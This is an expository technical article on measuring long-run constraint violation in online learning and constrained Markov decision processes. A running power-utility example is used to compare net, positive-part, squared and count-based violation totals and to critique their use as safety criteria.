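# Long-run constraint violation as a safety criterion when constraints change over time

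## A learning agent under changing constraints

Long-run constraint violation measures how far a learning agent exceeds its limits in total over many decisions. It is used when the limits change and the agent has to act before it knows what they are. Learning theorists have used such totals to compare algorithms since the 2000s. Some researchers have since proposed the total as a safety criterion, under which an agent counts as safe if its total violation stays small, even if some of its decisions broke the constraint.

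LibreTexts' *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities*, a textbook page by Seth Blumsack, illustrates the problem with a small electric utility that has three plants. In an hour, Colchester can produce 100 megawatt-hours at $10 each, Warren 75 at $30 and Burke 20 at $60, and the three together have $85 in fixed costs. The utility runs its cheapest plant first, so producing 150 megawatt-hours in an hour costs $2,585. But large plants take time to start, so the utility has to commit them hours, days or even weeks ahead, based on a forecast. It cuts back some generators if the forecast was too high and uses expensive units that start quickly if it was too low. The US energy regulator, FERC, describes much the same sequence in wholesale markets, where the grid operator uses a forecast to schedule supply for each hour of the next day, then corrects the schedule every few minutes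 to match actual demand.

In a version without the corrections, the utility makes one choice an hour. In hour t it commits a quantity x_t and pays for all of it, used or not. Then it learns the demand, d_t. A *round* consists of one decision followed by the reveal of its cost and constraint, and T is the number of rounds. The *constraint function* g_t, here g_t(x) = d_t − x, measures whether the utility committed enough power. The decision was acceptable if the value is zero or below. A positive value is the size of the breach, so committing 150 megawatt-hours against a demand of 160 gives a breach of 10.

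*Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of events. In each round, the agent picks a decision from a fixed set that represents physical limits (for the utility, 0 to 195 megawatt-hours). It learns that round's cost and constraint functions only after it has committed, and it can use both in choosing its next decision. The utility's plant costs are fixed here to keep the arithmetic easy, but in general costs may change too.

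Models differ in how much the agent learns after each decision. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, distinguish *full feedback*, where the agent sees how every possible decision would have fared, from *bandit feedback*, where it sees only the result of the decision it made. (The name comes from slot machines, where gamblers see the result only for the arm they pulled.) The two are equivalent for the utility, which can calculate demand from its commitment and the size of the shortage. But when a constraint has several unknown coefficients, the single number from bandit feedback leaves most of them unknown.

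### Regret, and what it is measured against

Take three hours of the utility's life, with invented demands:

| Hour | Committed (MWh) | Demand (MWh) | g_t | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 140 | −35 | $3,335 |
| 2 | 150 | 160 | +10 | $2,585 |
| 3 | 165 | 150 | −15 | $3,035 |

The agent's total cost is $8,955. Whether that is good depends on what else the utility could have done. *Regret* is the agent's total cost minus that of a stated alternative, the *comparator*. A decision that satisfies every round's constraint is a *common feasible point*, and Liu and colleagues use the cheapest such decision, repeated in every round, as the comparator. Here that is 160 megawatt-hours, which would have cost $8,655, so the regret is $300.

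Regret depends on the comparator. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) also measures regret against sequences of decisions that may change from round to round. Over the same three hours, a utility that matched demand exactly would have paid $7,755, so the regret against that sequence is $1,200.

Regret can also be negative. If the utility had committed 150 megawatt-hours in all three hours, it would have paid $900 less than the fixed comparator, but ten megawatt-hours of demand would have gone unserved in the second hour. Low regret therefore means little without the violation, and the papers in this field report both.

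Over a long run both totals usually grow, and theorists try to control how fast. Suppose a utility's accumulated shortage after T hours is √T megawatt-hours. After 10,000 hours, or almost fourteen months, it has been short by 100 megawatt-hours in all, an average of 0.01 per hour. A utility that fell short by one megawatt-hour every hour would have accumulated a shortage of 10,000 megawatt-hours. The slower growth is *sublinear*, meaning that the average per round tends to zero as the number of rounds increases, although the total may never stop rising. Theorists write O(√T) for a quantity that is at most some constant times √T, where the constant can be large.

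### Four kinds of constraint

How hard the agent's task is depends a good deal on what it can know about the constraint beforehand.

The constraint may be known and fixed. For example, a contract may cap what the utility can send over a neighbor's line at 180 megawatt-hours per hour. The utility knows the cap before its first decision, so it has nothing to learn about the constraint, and any difficulty comes from the costs or the computation.

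A constraint may also be fixed but unknown, like the load at which an old transformer overheats when nobody has measured it. The agent has to learn the limit by trial and error, but what it learns stays true.

Constraints can also vary at random around a fixed average. *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (Yu, Neely and Wei, 2017) models each round's constraint as an independent draw from one unknown distribution, and the agent sees the draw only after deciding. Suppose demand is 140 or 160 megawatt-hours with equal chance. Committing 150 satisfies the constraint on average but leaves customers short in half of all hours. The paper's comparator has to meet the constraint only on average, and its model allows rounds in which no decision would have been acceptable. Yu and colleagues add that the same set-up covers a fixed constraint that the agent observes through noise,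 so it also applies to the old transformer if its thermometer is unreliable.

Last, the constraint may change arbitrarily. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, model this as a repeated game against an opponent called Nature, whose moves the decision maker cannot predict from statistics or strategic reasoning. For a utility, a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of demands requires no model of demand, so a heat wave or a new factory cannot invalidate it. But Mannor and colleagues proved that the decision maker cannot in general meet such a constraint on average and also earn as much as the best fixed choice in hindsight would have. *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2017) derives stronger guarantees when the constraints are drawn independently from one distribution, even if the objective keeps changing arbitrarily.

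Real demand falls between the random and arbitrary cases, with a daily cycle, a slow trend and an occasional jump. Liu and colleagues define a separate mathematical class for each of these patterns. Stradi and colleagues instead use a single number, the total deviation of the constraints' average values from one fixed set of values. This number is zero when the averages never change and grows at most in proportion to T.

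### Constrained Markov decision processes

In the three-hour example, the decision in one hour did not affect the others. A battery links the hours, because energy the utility discharges at noon is not available at six. The standard model for linked decisions is the Markov decision process. It has *states* (the hour, the battery's charge, the weather), *actions* (charge, discharge, start a plant), and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over several actions, for each state. An *episode* is a run of fixed length, such as a day of 24 hourly steps. Each step yields a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the episode.

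A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second score, which the agent must keep on the right side of a threshold but need not maximize. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, treat this score as a cost, such as resource consumption, whose expected total must not exceed a limit. The score can also measure something good, with the threshold as a minimum. Suppose the utility's score each hour is the share of demand it serves, so that a perfect day scores 24. If the threshold is 23 and a policy's expected total is 22.5, the policy violates the constraint by 0.5. When violations are summed over a long run, each episode, here a day, counts as one round, and the value of g_t for this round is 0.5.

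The expected daily total already involves some averaging. Good hours make up for bad ones within the day, and lucky days make up for unlucky ones because the total is an expectation. Suppose a cautious policy always scores 24 and a cheap one always scores 22. A utility that chooses between them by coin toss each morning has an expected total of 23 and meets the threshold, though half its days score 22. Such mixing is often the best an agent can do under this kind of constraint. Stradi and colleagues make the same point about simple choices among a handful of options, where the best permitted choice may have to be randomized.

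Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven common ways to write a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One of the most popular is a limit on an expected total. They attribute its popularity to convenience, because the constrained score has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in one weighted sum. Other formulations limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the constraint to hold with certainty at every step.

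### How the long-run total became a safety criterion

The idea of judging a constraint by its long-run average began with limits on resources. Mannor and Tsitsiklis studied it in a 2006 paper that grew into their 2009 paper with Yu, using the example of a wireless transmitter. More power gives each message a better chance of arriving, but the power a message will need depends on other users and the state of the channel, which the transmitter cannot know in advance. Its operator cares about the rate of successful messages and about average power consumption, so it is natural to constrain the average. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, used long-run constraints to save computation. They worked in online convex optimization, where an agent makes repeated decisions under bowl-shaped cost functions that it sees only afterwards. The standard method takes a step toward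 lower cost and then moves the decision back to the nearest permitted point. Finding that point is trivial when the permitted set is a ball, but when the set has a complicated shape, it means solving a separate optimization problem in every round. Mahdavi and colleagues skipped that step. Their constraint was fixed and the agent knew it from the start, but some decisions could violate it as long as it held over the whole run.

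Safety became a motivation later, in Sun, Dey and Kapoor's *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2016). Their example was a robot navigating an unfamiliar place, where each action could cause a collision or endanger people nearby. Ideally, they wrote, the robot would keep its risk under a threshold in every round. They said no agent can do this exactly when the constraint changes arbitrarily, so they limited the long-run average instead. They also noticed that methods like those Mahdavi and colleagues had built for one fixed constraint could handle changing ones.

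Ding and Lavaei (2023) give the fullest statement of the proposal in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, first posted in 2022. In their constrained Markov decision process, the rewards, the constrained score and the probabilities of moving between states may all change from one episode to the next, as long as the changes add up to no more than a *variation budget* that the agent knows. The agent also knows each episode's threshold, but not how the score depends on its actions. It observes the score only for the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Ding and Lavaei compare the agent's reward with that of the best policy for each separate episode, and they judge its safety by a single total over all the episodes, which they call constraint violation in the long run.

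One of their two reasons for judging the constraint this way comes from applications. In supply chains and energy systems, they write, the constraint is that supply must balance unknown, changing demand, and so long as the two balance in the long run, "the policy is considered safe." The three hours in the table would meet this standard, because although the utility fell ten megawatt-hours short in the second hour, it committed 40 more than its customers used over all three.

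Ding and Lavaei's other reason is that the agent may be unable to satisfy the constraint in every episode, because the constrained score is unknown beforehand and changes over time. They therefore ask instead that the agent's surpluses and shortfalls across all episodes add up to zero or more.

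## How violation is added up

To get their long-run total, Ding and Lavaei subtract each episode's expected score from its threshold, add up these differences g_t over all episodes, and replace the sum with zero if it is negative. This total is [Σ g_t]_+, or *net violation*, where [a]_+ is the *positive part* of a, equal to a if a is positive and zero otherwise. Slack in one episode can cancel a breach in another because the positive part is taken after the sum. If the positive part of each difference is taken before summing, the total is Σ [g_t]_+, or *positive-part violation*, and nothing cancels between episodes.

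### Six measures of the same eight hours

Suppose the utility's shortages over eight hours are 3, −1, 2, −4, 0, 1, −2 and 1 megawatt-hours, where a negative number is a surplus.

| Hour | g_t | [g_t]_+ | ([g_t]_+)² | Sum of g_t so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
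| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 7 | 15 | |

The shortages and surpluses cancel out, so the net violation is zero. Over the eight hours the utility committed exactly as much energy as its customers wanted, but some of it in the wrong hours. The positive-part violation is 7 megawatt-hours, the energy that customers wanted and did not get.

Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, proposed adding up the squares of the positive parts, Σ ([g_t]_+)², which gives 15 here. They wanted a total that allows no cancellation and weighs large breaches heavily. The first hour contributes 3 of the 7 megawatt-hours of shortage, but 9 of the 15 in the squared sum. Squaring shrinks breaches smaller than one unit. A hundred shortages of 0.1 megawatt-hours add up to 10, but their squares add up to only 1. In kilowatt-hours, the same shortages are 100 each and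 their squares add up to a million, so the squared sum means little unless the unit is given.

The *number of violating rounds* is four, because g_t is above zero in hours 1, 3, 6 and 8. This count gives a shortage of 3 megawatt-hours the same weight as a shortage of 1. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) write in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that they do not want an agent to violate its constraints too often while it learns, but they add up the sizes of the breaches instead of counting them.

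The *largest single violation*, max_t [g_t]_+, is 3. Yuan and Lamperski proved a bound on it for one of their algorithms when there is a single smooth constraint that never changes. If the run is long enough and the first violation is small enough, every violation stays below a constant times T^(−1/6). Making this bound ten times smaller takes a million times as many rounds.

The last column of the table is the *running balance*, the sum of g_t up to the present round without taking positive parts. It peaks at 4 after the third hour, which matters if a battery has to cover the shortages. The order of the hours affects this peak but none of the other five measures. The peak would have been 7 if all the shortages had come first, whereas the balance would never have risen above zero if all the surpluses had.

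Most theorems bound the total violation only at the end of the run, so a signed sum can be higher partway through. For two of their algorithms, Efroni and colleagues bound the signed sum after every episode, which also bounds its peak. Cumulative positive-part violation never falls, so a bound at the end of the run also covers every earlier round, but it can be very loose early on. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) tightens the early bounds of a previous method by Sinha and Vaze. In a run of T rounds, the bound after t rounds drops from order √T to order √t, ignoring logarithms. If constants are also ignored, the bound after the first 100 rounds of a 10,000-round run drops from 100 to 10.

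### Rival names

Papers use different names for the two main totals. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, call net violation *weak* and positive-part violation *strong*. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, call these *soft* and *hard*, and reserve *zero* violation for an agent that satisfies the constraint in every episode. They warn that an agent can alternate between unsafe and overcautious episodes and still have a soft violation of zero, and cite experiments in which this happened. Yuan and Lamperski use *clipped* for anything that involves positive parts.

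The phrase "cumulative constraint violation" has two meanings. Yi and colleagues use it for the positive-part total. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, use it for the plain sum Σ g_t, in which negative terms can cancel positive ones and the total can be negative. Comparing two theorems on cumulative constraint violation therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

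### How the measures limit one another

Net violation never exceeds positive-part violation. In each round g_t ≤ [g_t]_+, because taking the positive part raises negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Summing over the rounds gives Σ g_t ≤ Σ [g_t]_+. The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality still holds if we replace a negative sum on the left with zero. Any limit on positive-part violation therefore also limits net violation. The same argument, applied to the rounds up to the peak, shows that the highest running balance cannot exceed positive-part violation. Over the eight hours, net violation is 0, the highest running balance is 4 and positive-part violation is 7.

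A limit on net violation barely restricts the positive-part total. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a policy's cost is −1 if it is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. If an agent runs K episodes, half with safe policies and half with unsafe ones, its net violation is 0 but its positive-part violation is K/2. The positive-part average stays at one half per episode however long the agent continues this way.

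The second basic inequality uses the squared sum to put an upper limit on positive-part violation. Let a_t be [g_t]_+ and S be the sum of all the a_t, so the average breach per round is S/T. The sum of squared differences from this average, Σ (a_t − S/T)², cannot be negative. Expanding it gives Σ a_t² − S²/T ≥ 0, and therefore S ≤ √(T · Σ a_t²). For the eight hours, the limit is √(8 × 15), or about 11, while the actual total is 7. Rounds without a breach add nothing to S or Σ a_t², so the number of violating rounds can replace T, which lowers the limit to √(4 × 15), or about 7.7.

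Yuan and Lamperski use this inequality to compare their results with older ones. They prove that their algorithm keeps the squared sum below a constant times √T, so positive-part violation stays below a constant times T^(3/4). The inequality alone cannot give a better bound. For example, an agent that breaches its constraint by 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds has a squared sum of 100, which is √T, and a positive-part violation of 1,000, which is T^(3/4).

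In the other direction, Yi and colleagues point out that if no breach can be larger than some number F, then each squared breach is at most F times the breach itself. The squared sum is then at most F times the positive-part violation. In the eight-hour example, with F = 3, the squared sum is 15 and the limit is 21. So when the constraints have a known maximum, the squared sum is sublinear exactly when the positive-part violation is. The two can still grow at different rates, and a bound on the positive-part violation is more demanding than the same bound on the squared sum. If the positive-part violation grows like √T, the squared sum grows no faster than √T, but a squared sum that grows like √T guarantees only that the positive-part violation grows no faster than T^(3/4).

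No such relation exists for the number of violating rounds. A thousand breaches of a thousandth of a megawatt-hour add up to the same total as a single breach of 1 megawatt-hour. Multiplying the number of violating rounds by the largest violation gives an upper bound on positive-part violation. For the eight hours, this bound is 4 × 3 = 12.

### Three levels of cancellation

The cancellation between episodes shown by Zhu and colleagues' alternating agent also happens between rounds in actual runs. Yuan and Lamperski tested several algorithms, in runs of up to 20,000 rounds with random costs, on a small problem in which the agent picks two numbers whose absolute values may add up to at most 1. The algorithm of Mahdavi and colleagues repeatedly crossed the boundary of the permitted set. Its positive-part violation was very high and its net violation very small, as expected if slack in some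 rounds was canceling breaches in others. Yuan and Lamperski's own algorithm, which penalizes only the positive part, followed the boundary closely.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state that they do not consider such behavior safe in practice. According to Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, a small net total gives a guarantee for the final mixture policy, but not for the learning that led to it. A *mixture policy* picks one of the policies from the run at random for each episode, much like the utility that tossed a coin each morning. If the constraint is fixed, the mixture's expected violation equals the average of g_t over the run, which is zero for the alternating agent. The guarantee is weaker when constraints change, because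 the average includes constraints that may no longer apply.

Positive-part violation stops slack in one episode from cancelling a breach in another. Slack can still cancel breaches within an episode, because Efroni and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both add up an episode's steps before taking the positive part. Suppose the eight hours in the table are the steps of one episode, and the limit on the total shortage is zero. The episode's g_t is then zero, and so is its positive-part violation, even though customers went short in four of the eight hours.

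A utility can prevent this by redefining the cost of a step as the size of the shortage in that hour, or zero if there is no shortage. The total cost of the episode is then 7. But a limit of zero on the new cost would forbid shortages altogether, so a utility that can't avoid every shortage has to decide how much unserved demand per episode it will accept.

The third kind of cancellation is between the random outcomes of one policy. If a policy is equally likely to leave the utility 10 megawatt-hours short or 10 over, its expected violation is zero. Its expected shortage is 5 megawatt-hours, because customers go without 10 half the time and the surplus the other half of the time does not make up for it. After a hundred such episodes, the positive-part violation, as Zhu and colleagues define it, is still zero, while the expected unserved demand is 500 megawatt-hours.

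Randomness in the constraint itself can cancel in the same way. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) defines a positive-part total for constraints that vary at random around a fixed average, and uses the average constraint in every term. Very safe episodes later cannot make up for large early breaches, but an episode with an unusually strict constraint adds nothing to the total if the policy would have satisfied the average one.

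Using realized values instead makes the task much harder. In *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026), hard violation is the sum of the positive parts of the realized constraint values, and the comparator must satisfy every realized constraint. The paper proves that regret and this violation cannot both be sublinear if the noise distribution may vary. If the distribution is a fixed Gaussian, they cannot both stay below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

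A run of two days, with two hours each, shows all three levels together. The agent follows a different policy each day, and each policy has two equally likely outcomes. The entries are shortages in megawatt-hours.

| Day | Outcome | First hour | Second hour | Day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 1 | B | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | A | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | −5 | −4 |

The expected total is 1 on the first day and −1 on the second, so the net violation is 0. Taking the positive part of each day's expected total gives 1 + 0 = 1. Taking it for each outcome before averaging gives 2 on the first day and 1 on the second, or 3. And if surpluses in one hour cannot make up for shortages in the other, the expected shortage is 4 on the first day and 2 on the second, or 6. With z for the shortage in a single hour, h for the hour and E for the average over outcomes, these four totals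 are

[Σ_t E Σ_h z]_+ ≤ Σ_t [E Σ_h z]_+ ≤ Σ_t E [Σ_h z]_+ ≤ Σ_t E Σ_h [z]_+.

From left to right, the positive part moves inside the sum over days, then the average over outcomes, then the sum over hours. Each move raises the total or leaves it unchanged, because the positive part of a sum or average is never more than the sum or average of the positive parts.

### Several constraints at once

With more than one constraint, slack in one can also cancel a breach in another. Suppose the utility serves two towns, North and South, and has no line between them, so that spare energy in one is useless in the other. Each town has its own constraint. Consider three cases, each lasting eight hours:

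- Case 1: North is 1 megawatt-hour short in every hour, and South is 1 over.
- Case 2: North alternates between 1 short and 1 over, and South is exactly in balance.
- Case 3: The towns take turns, with one of them 1 short and the other 1 over.

*Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and Mo, 2026) compares two ways of combining constraints. The first sums each constraint i over time, takes the positive part, and then sums over the constraints, which gives Σ_i [Σ_t g_{t,i}]_+. The second sums the constraints within each round, takes the positive part, and then sums over the rounds, which gives Σ_t [Σ_i g_{t,i}]_+. The table lists both, along with three totals in which one town's surplus cannot cancel the other's shortage.

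| Total | Formula | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours added first | Σ_i [Σ_t g_{t,i}]_+ | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Towns added first | Σ_t [Σ_i g_{t,i}]_+ | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Worst town overall | max_i Σ_t [g_{t,i}]_+ | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst town in each hour | Σ_t [max_i g_{t,i}]_+ | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| All shortages | Σ_t Σ_i [g_{t,i}]_+ | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the total that adds constraints first as "strictly harder" to keep small, and also as "generally incomparable" with the other total. Only "incomparable" is right in general, because adding the hours first gives the higher total in case 1 and adding the towns first gives the higher total in case 2. In case 3 both totals are zero, although one town or the other goes short in every hour.

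The other three totals do count the shortages in case 3, and the choice among them matters less. Efroni and colleagues report the total for the worst constraint overall. Yuan and Lamperski, in their experiments, merge all the constraints into one by taking the worst in each round. The first total is never larger than the second, which is never larger than the sum of all the breaches. With m constraints, that sum is at most m times the total for the worst constraint. If one of the three is sublinear, the others are too, as long as the number of constraints stays fixed.

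Yi and colleagues treat the constraints as the coordinates of a vector and measure its length. One can add up the positive parts over time and take the length of the result, or take the length in each round and add up the lengths. The second total is at least as large as the first and at most √m times as large. Case 3 reaches that upper limit. Each town is short by 4 in all, so the first method gives √32, or about 5.7, while the second gives 8, which is √2 times as much.

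Combining constraints also requires a common unit. A utility with limits on both unserved demand and emissions has to decide how many tons of carbon dioxide count as much as a megawatt-hour of shortage. That decision can change which constraint counts as the most violated. If the total adds the constraints together first, the decision also determines how much slack on emissions cancels a shortage.

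## What a bound on total violation says about safety

A "bounded" total violation can mean three things. The total may stay below a fixed number however long the run lasts. It may grow sublinearly, which means it can keep rising forever while the average violation per round tends to zero. Or the average may stay below some threshold, which allows the total to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

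In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) prove that positive-part violation stays below a constant, apart from logarithmic factors, in a constrained Markov decision process whose rules do not change. Liu and colleagues obtain a constant for changing constraints, but only if the constraint moves by no more than about 1/T per round, so a run ten times as long needs a constraint that moves a tenth as fast. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses "bounded" in the threshold sense. Its algorithm learns for a while and then returns a policy with "ε-bounded violation", meaning an expected violation of at most ε per episode. If ε is 0.01, the total can reach 100 after 10,000 episodes and 10,000 after a million.

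Most theorems about arbitrarily changing constraints prove that total violation grows sublinearly, and it can in fact keep growing. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) constructs a run in which this happens to what the paper calls the best known algorithm for this setting. Earlier proofs limit the algorithm's positive-part violation to order T^(1/3) when a decision consists of two numbers, and to order √T otherwise. In the constructed run, the costs draw the agent to a point on the edge of the permitted region, a new constraint cuts off just that point, and the process repeats. With two numbers per decision and T = 10,000, the agent makes about 1,000 breaches of 0.01 each, if we ignore constants. The total is 10, or T^(1/4), and it rises without limit in longer runs. With more numbers per decision,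 the growth gets close to √T.

The table compares four growth rates, again ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues give T^(3/4) as the standard rate for arbitrary constraints. Müller and colleagues proved the T^0.93 rate in their 2024 paper on unknown constrained Markov decision processes.

| Growth | Total, T = 10,000 | Average per round | Total, T = 1,000,000 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
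| T^(1/3) | 22 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| T^(1/2) | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| T^0.93 | 5,200 | 0.52 | 380,000 | 0.38 |

All four rates are sublinear, but they give a utility very different guarantees. After 10,000 hours, the average shortage could be 2 kilowatt-hours per hour under one rate and about 520 under another. At the slowest-improving rate, the bound on the average is still about 380 after a million hours (114 years), and it takes about 200 trillion hours to reach 100.

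### Counting the bad rounds

A limit on positive-part violation also limits how many rounds can go badly wrong. Let V be the positive-part violation, and let N be the number of rounds that breach the constraint by ε or more. Those rounds contribute at least Nε to V, and the other rounds contribute at least zero, so N ≤ V/ε. In the eight-hour example, V was 7, so at most three hours could have been short by 2 megawatt-hours or more, and two actually were.

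Suppose the total violation V is 100 after 10,000 rounds. Then at most 100 rounds, or 1%, had a breach of 1 or more, and at most 1,000 had a breach of 0.1 or more. But every round could have had a breach of 0.01, so the rule doesn't limit the total number of breaches.

Müller and colleagues (2024) use this rule to explain in what sense their algorithm is safe while it learns. They call a policy ε-safe if it violates no constraint by ε or more. If positive-part violation over K episodes grows no faster than K^α, with α below 1, then the share of episodes whose policy is not ε-safe is at most of order K^(α−1)/ε, which tends to zero as K grows. They conclude that the algorithm is approximately safe in most episodes. They do not claim safety in every episode, because an agent that starts with no knowledge of the constraint can learn that an action is unsafe only by trying it at least once.

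How soon "most episodes" becomes true depends on α. Müller and colleagues stated the rule in 2023 for an algorithm with a rate of √K. At that rate, if constants are ignored, at most 1% of 10,000 episodes can have a violation of 1 or more. At the 2024 paper's rate of K^0.93, up to 52% can, and all of them can have a violation of 0.5 or more.

The 2024 paper also describes how to turn approximate safety into strict safety in most episodes, by making the agent aim for a slightly stricter threshold. An episode then breaks the original constraint only if it misses the stricter one by more than the difference between them. For a violation bound of order K^α, the proposed difference is of order K^((α−1)/2). With 10,000 episodes and a bound of √K, the agent tightens the threshold by 0.1 and at most 10% of episodes are unsafe. With a bound of K^0.93, it tightens the threshold by 0.72 and up to 72%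 of episodes may still be unsafe. The algorithm did better than this in simulations, but Müller and colleagues chose its settings by experiment. They report that with the settings from the theorem, the algorithm takes many episodes to show any benefit.

The counting rule fails for net violation because rounds with slack contribute less than zero. For Zhu and colleagues' alternating agent, the rule gives a maximum of zero breaches, yet half the agent's episodes are unsafe. If slack never exceeds M per round, the number of breaches is still limited. The sum of g_t is then at least Nε − (T − N)M, so if the sum is zero, N is at most T·M/(M + ε). For example, a utility whose surpluses never exceed 35 megawatt-hours can have zero net violation with shortages of 10 megawatt-hours in 78% of all hours. Seven such shortages are canceled by two surpluses of 35, and the pattern can repeat indefinitely.

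Even when only positive parts are summed, a sublinear total allows breaches to continue forever. An agent that breaches its constraint by 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a total of only about √T after T rounds. For fixed constraints, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger guarantee in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*. With high probability, only finitely many episodes in an endless run have a violation above ε, for every ε > 0 at once, so the violation tends to zero. But their bound on the number of such episodes grows like 1/ε^7, so halving ε makes it 128 times as large.

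### Bounds that are too large to use

The figures above use 1 for every constant, but real constants can be so large that a bound is uninformative for any feasible run. Consider a problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the size on which Müller and colleagues tested their 2024 algorithm. No episode can have a violation above 5, so a bound on the total over K episodes is informative only if it is below 5K. Kitamura and colleagues list how several bounds depend on problem size. If some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of 1, the factor in front of K^0.93 is about 4,700, and the bound stays above 5K until K exceeds 10^40.

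Some bounds are better. For a method by Efroni and colleagues that solves a linear program in every episode, the bound is about 280√K. It drops below 5K after 3,125 episodes, or eight and a half years if an episode is a day. Guaranteeing an average violation of at most 0.1 would take 7.8 million episodes. These figures omit logarithms and purely numerical factors.

The near-constant bound of Zuo and colleagues has the same problem. Their agent tightens its threshold by a margin that shrinks over time, and their proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode until the margin is small enough. In their test problem, with 20 states, five actions and five steps, this first phase lasts more than 10^20 episodes by their formulas. The total violation stays below a constant, but so would that of an agent that broke the constraint as badly as possible in one episode a day for billions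 of years.

In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the agent's violation stayed near zero, which is encouraging. But they had multiplied the margin by 10^−5 because the theoretical one was too conservative. The experiments are therefore evidence for the method with a much smaller margin than the theorem covers. A utility that wants a guarantee has to put its own numbers into the full bound and check whether the result is below the largest violation that could occur anyway.

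### One large breach or many small ones

Suppose the constants are small enough to ignore and the utility keeps its total shortage to 100 megawatt-hours over 10,000 hours. The shortage could be spread evenly, at 0.01 megawatt-hours per hour, which customers would hardly notice. It could also all fall in a single hour with a demand of 150 megawatt-hours, leaving two thirds of that demand unserved.

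Adding up the squares of the shortages distinguishes the two cases, since the sum is 1 for the small shortages and 10,000 for the large one. A limit on the sum of squares also limits the largest breach, because no single square can exceed the sum. If the sum of squares is at most √T, the largest breach is at most T^(1/4), which is 10 megawatt-hours after 10,000 hours. This limit loosens as the run gets longer, rising to about 32 megawatt-hours after a million hours.

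A cap on each breach would be better than a bound on the total. Yuan and Lamperski's cap is of order T^(−1/6), which is about 0.22 times a constant for 10,000 rounds. They extend it to several constraints by replacing them with one smooth function that is never below the largest. But the cap holds only for constraints that do not change. If the utility commits 150 megawatt-hours and demand jumps to 195, the utility is 45 megawatt-hours short whatever algorithm it uses. Capping single breaches when constraints change requires a limit on how far the constraint can jump.

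A limit on every step can also be too strict. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of energy for a short time but must not drain its battery. Safety here depends on the total energy used over the flight, and a limit on each step would rule out harmless maneuvers.

Another reply is to redefine g_t so that it measures harm. Suppose some customers have agreed to cut their use when asked, so the first 5 megawatt-hours of any shortage do no harm, and each further megawatt-hour counts as 10 units. The hour with a shortage of 100 then counts as 950, and the 10,000 tiny shortages count as zero. This works if harm rises smoothly and ever more steeply. Balasundaram and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume that constraint functions are convex, which rules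 out sudden jumps. But harm jumps if a shortage above 20 megawatt-hours makes the whole grid collapse. The utility can replace the jump with a steep straight line that never understates the harm, but it will then overstate the harm from moderate shortages.

### Breaches close together

Zuo and colleagues say that violations in power grids build up mechanical or thermal stress, and they give this as a reason not to let slack cancel breaches. But thermal stress also depends on when the violations happen. For example, a transformer might warm by 10 degrees in each hour of overload, cool by 10 degrees in each hour without one until it is back to normal, and suffer damage at 50 degrees above normal. Ten hourly overloads of 1 megawatt-hour in a row would warm it by 100 degrees and damage it. The same ten overloads in alternate hours would add up to the same total violation but never warm it by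 more than 10 degrees.

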